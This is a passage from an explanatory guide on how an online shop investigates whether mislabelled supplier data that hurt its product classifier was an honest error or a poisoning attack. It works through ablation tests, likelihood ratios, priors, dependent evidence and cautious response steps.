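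These runs also make bad luck and a general bug unlikely explanations. The drop recurred with five seeds. Every run used the current code, so a general bug would have lowered accuracy without D's records too. A bug in how the shop imports D's files could still be responsible. Deleting D's batch removed more car seats than the control deletions did, but this can't explain the recovery, because losing correct examples would normally lower accuracy on car seats.

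If no single deletion had restored accuracy, the team would have tried removing several suppliers' records together.

Finally, the staff relabel the 400 records without seeing D's labels or knowing which supplier sent them. They find that 310 are car seats that D had labelled "toys". At D's usual error rate of 3%, about 12 labels would be wrong. The original files contain the same 310 errors, so the shop's import software didn't cause them.

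If the staff had found only about 12 errors, the removal test would still have pointed to the batch, and altered inputs would have become the most likely explanation.

### Damaged data, but not yet an attack

The team now has good evidence that false labels in D's records caused the drop, but no test so far shows whether anyone intended it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) argues that attackers can manipulate labels easily because label errors are already common, especially in data from external sources.

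In CoSAI's sample procedure for detecting poisoned training data, a person reviews the scores from scans for distribution shift and unusual labels, then confirms that poisoning is likely. The scores can't show intent, so the reviewer would need other evidence of it.

The tiny p-value doesn't help either, because it only rules out chance. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same mistake in investigations of nurses and doctors suspected of killing patients. In 1988 prosecutors tried Jane Bolding, an American nurse, for murder. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 heart attacks, while the number in comparable periods under other nurses had never exceeded five. An expert testified that the odds of so many happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed she was present but didn't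 connect her with a crime.

Green and colleagues stress that such cases involve uncertainty about whether anyone committed a crime and, if so, who did. The shop likewise doesn't know whether the labels were an attack. If they were, the attacker could be D's management, one of its employees or an outsider with a stolen password.

### Combining the evidence of intent

The upload log shows that the 400 records arrived outside D's delivery schedule, from a new account. To combine this with the repeated label, the team needs a likelihood ratio for each sign, which is the probability of seeing it in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in an honest error. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, give the odds form of Bayes' rule:

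odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The earlier examples assumed 200 innocent drops in accuracy for every attack. Suppose 180 of those come from chance, distribution shift or faults in the shop's own software, and the other 20 from honest errors in the suppliers' labels. The tests have ruled out the first three causes, so the prior odds of an attack are now 1 to 20.

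Suppose also that a single repeated wrong label occurs in 90% of attacks and 30% of honest errors, a ratio of 3. An unscheduled upload from a new account occurs in 50% of attacks and 5% of honest errors, a ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent within each group,

1/20 × 3 × 10 = 1.5

The odds of an attack are 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Of 2,100 batches with false labels, 100 are attacks and 2,000 are honest errors. Both signs appear in 45 of the attacks and 30 of the honest errors, so 45 of the 75 batches with both signs, or 60%, are attacks. Someone who noticed only that 1.5% of honest errors have both signs might conclude that a batch with both signs has a 1.5% chance of being an honest error. This mistake, which Fenton and Neil call the prosecutor's fallacy, ignores how much more common honest errors are than attacks.

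"Honest error" also has to include every alternative to an attack. Suppose two thirds of honest errors come from careless labellers and one third from software faults on the supplier's side, such as a form whose default category is "toys". A single repeated label appears in 5% of the first group and 80% of the second, so it appears in 30% of honest errors overall. An investigator who compared an attack only with careless labelling would get a ratio of 90/5, or 18, instead of 90/30, or 3.

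### How much the result depends on the prior

All these inputs are judgements, and the prior is the hardest to check. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and two reported poisoning. One gave few details. The other said that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, were stalling or sabotaging the labelling of training data. Another participant described a badly configured filter that had an effect like a poisoning attack, because it left one family of malware overrepresented and made the model worse.

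The survey therefore offers some evidence that labellers commit sabotage and that innocent faults can resemble it. The shop can't get the prior odds from it, because the survey didn't count honest labelling errors. Nor can the shop simply look up a better figure, since Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) report in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that there are still no practical standards for collecting AI security incidents.

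The table gives the probability of an attack for different priors and different combined likelihood ratios.

| Prior odds of an attack | Combined ratio of 10 | Combined ratio of 30 | Combined ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 to 20 | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| 1 to 200 | 5% | 13% | 33% |

A team that reports "60%" without its assumptions gives a false impression of precision. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to find out next. For example, D might produce records showing that it opened the account for a new contractor. If such records are ten times as likely after an honest error as after an attack, the odds of an attack fall from 1.5 to 0.15, a probability of 13%.

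### Evidence that is not independent

The multiplication above is valid only if, among honest errors, batches from new accounts are no more likely than others to have a repeated wrong label. That may be false, because a new contractor needs a new account, may not know the delivery schedule, and may misread the instructions in the same way every time.

Suppose that every honest error with an unscheduled upload from a new account also has a repeated label. The two signs then appear together in 5% of honest errors instead of 1.5%. If they still appear together in 45% of attacks, the combined ratio is 9 instead of 30. The odds of an attack fall to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%.

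2 Hare Court (2017), a London barristers' chambers, describes a criminal case in which an expert made the same error. He put the chance of one cot death in a family like the defendant's at about 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. The court convicted the mother. Squaring the figure is valid only if the deaths are independent, and they may not be, because two children in one family share genes and surroundings.

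An investigation can also create dependence between pieces of evidence. In one of Fenton and Neil's examples, a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has a ratio of 5, for a combined ratio of 500. If the witness already knows about the match, they are more likely to identify the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, and the combined ratio falls to 300.

Similarly, an analyst who has heard about the 310 false labels may be quicker to call D's upload suspicious. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some investigators. The shop could give all six suppliers' upload logs to someone who doesn't know which batch caused the drop, and ask which uploads look unusual.

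### What to do before the verdict

The shop has to repair the model whether the labels were malicious or not. It can therefore take these steps without deciding on intent:

- **Roll back** to last month's model. This costs little here, because the two models' scores on the other 9,800 trusted listings differ by only two items. If the new model were much better elsewhere, the shop could use the old one for car seats alone.
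- **Quarantine** the 400 records and pause further uploads from the new account. An honest contractor who has misunderstood the instructions would keep making the same mistake.
- **Relabel** the batch, keeping a copy of the original labels as evidence.
- **Retrain** on the corrected data, then check the whole trusted set before release. If accuracy on car seats stays well below 91%, false labels were not the only problem.

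The team can also ask D who labelled the records and why D opened the account, but it should copy the logs first in case the person who answers is involved.

Accusing D, reporting it as an attacker and ending its contract are different, because they could do serious harm if the labels were an honest mistake. A simple rule compares the costs of the two possible errors:

minimum probability = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of missing an attacker)

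If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a real attacker, the shop should accuse D only if the probability that D's staff were responsible is above 90%. An estimate of 60% is too low, and it is the probability that anyone attacked, including people outside D. If half of such attacks involved stolen passwords, the probability that D's own staff were responsible would be 30%.

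Fenton and Neil show how differently the same evidence can affect two such questions. In their invented pub crime, DNA evidence multiplies the odds that the suspect left the DNA by 8,286, but the odds that he committed the crime by only 8.56. They also treat motive as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. A seller of unsafe car seats might gain if the shop filed them under toys and skipped a safety check, but that motive means little unless the seller has some connection with D or the account.

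A legal deadline for reporting the incident may pass before the team reaches a verdict. CoSAI notes that the rules vary by jurisdiction and industry, often with strict timelines, and that organisations need legal advice, so the shop should consult its lawyers early. If it has to notify someone before it knows the cause, it can report that one batch contained false labels and that it hasn't determined why.

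### The order of checks

The early checks take little effort and need no retraining. If misfiled products could endanger customers, the shop should roll back as soon as the fresh sample confirms the drop in step 4.

1. Copy the models, training data and logs.
2. Rescore the old model on the trusted set.
3. Score both models on every subset, and test the drops for significance.
4. Score both models on a fresh sample from the affected subset.
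5. Retrain without each suspect batch, and run random deletions as controls.
6. Relabel the responsible batch blind, and compare its error rate with the supplier's usual rate.
7. Roll back, quarantine the batch, correct the labels and retrain.
8. Estimate the odds of an attack under several priors, and look for evidence that would distinguish it from an honest error.
9. Accuse someone, report an attack or cut off the supplier only if the probability is high enough to justify the harm of being wrong.
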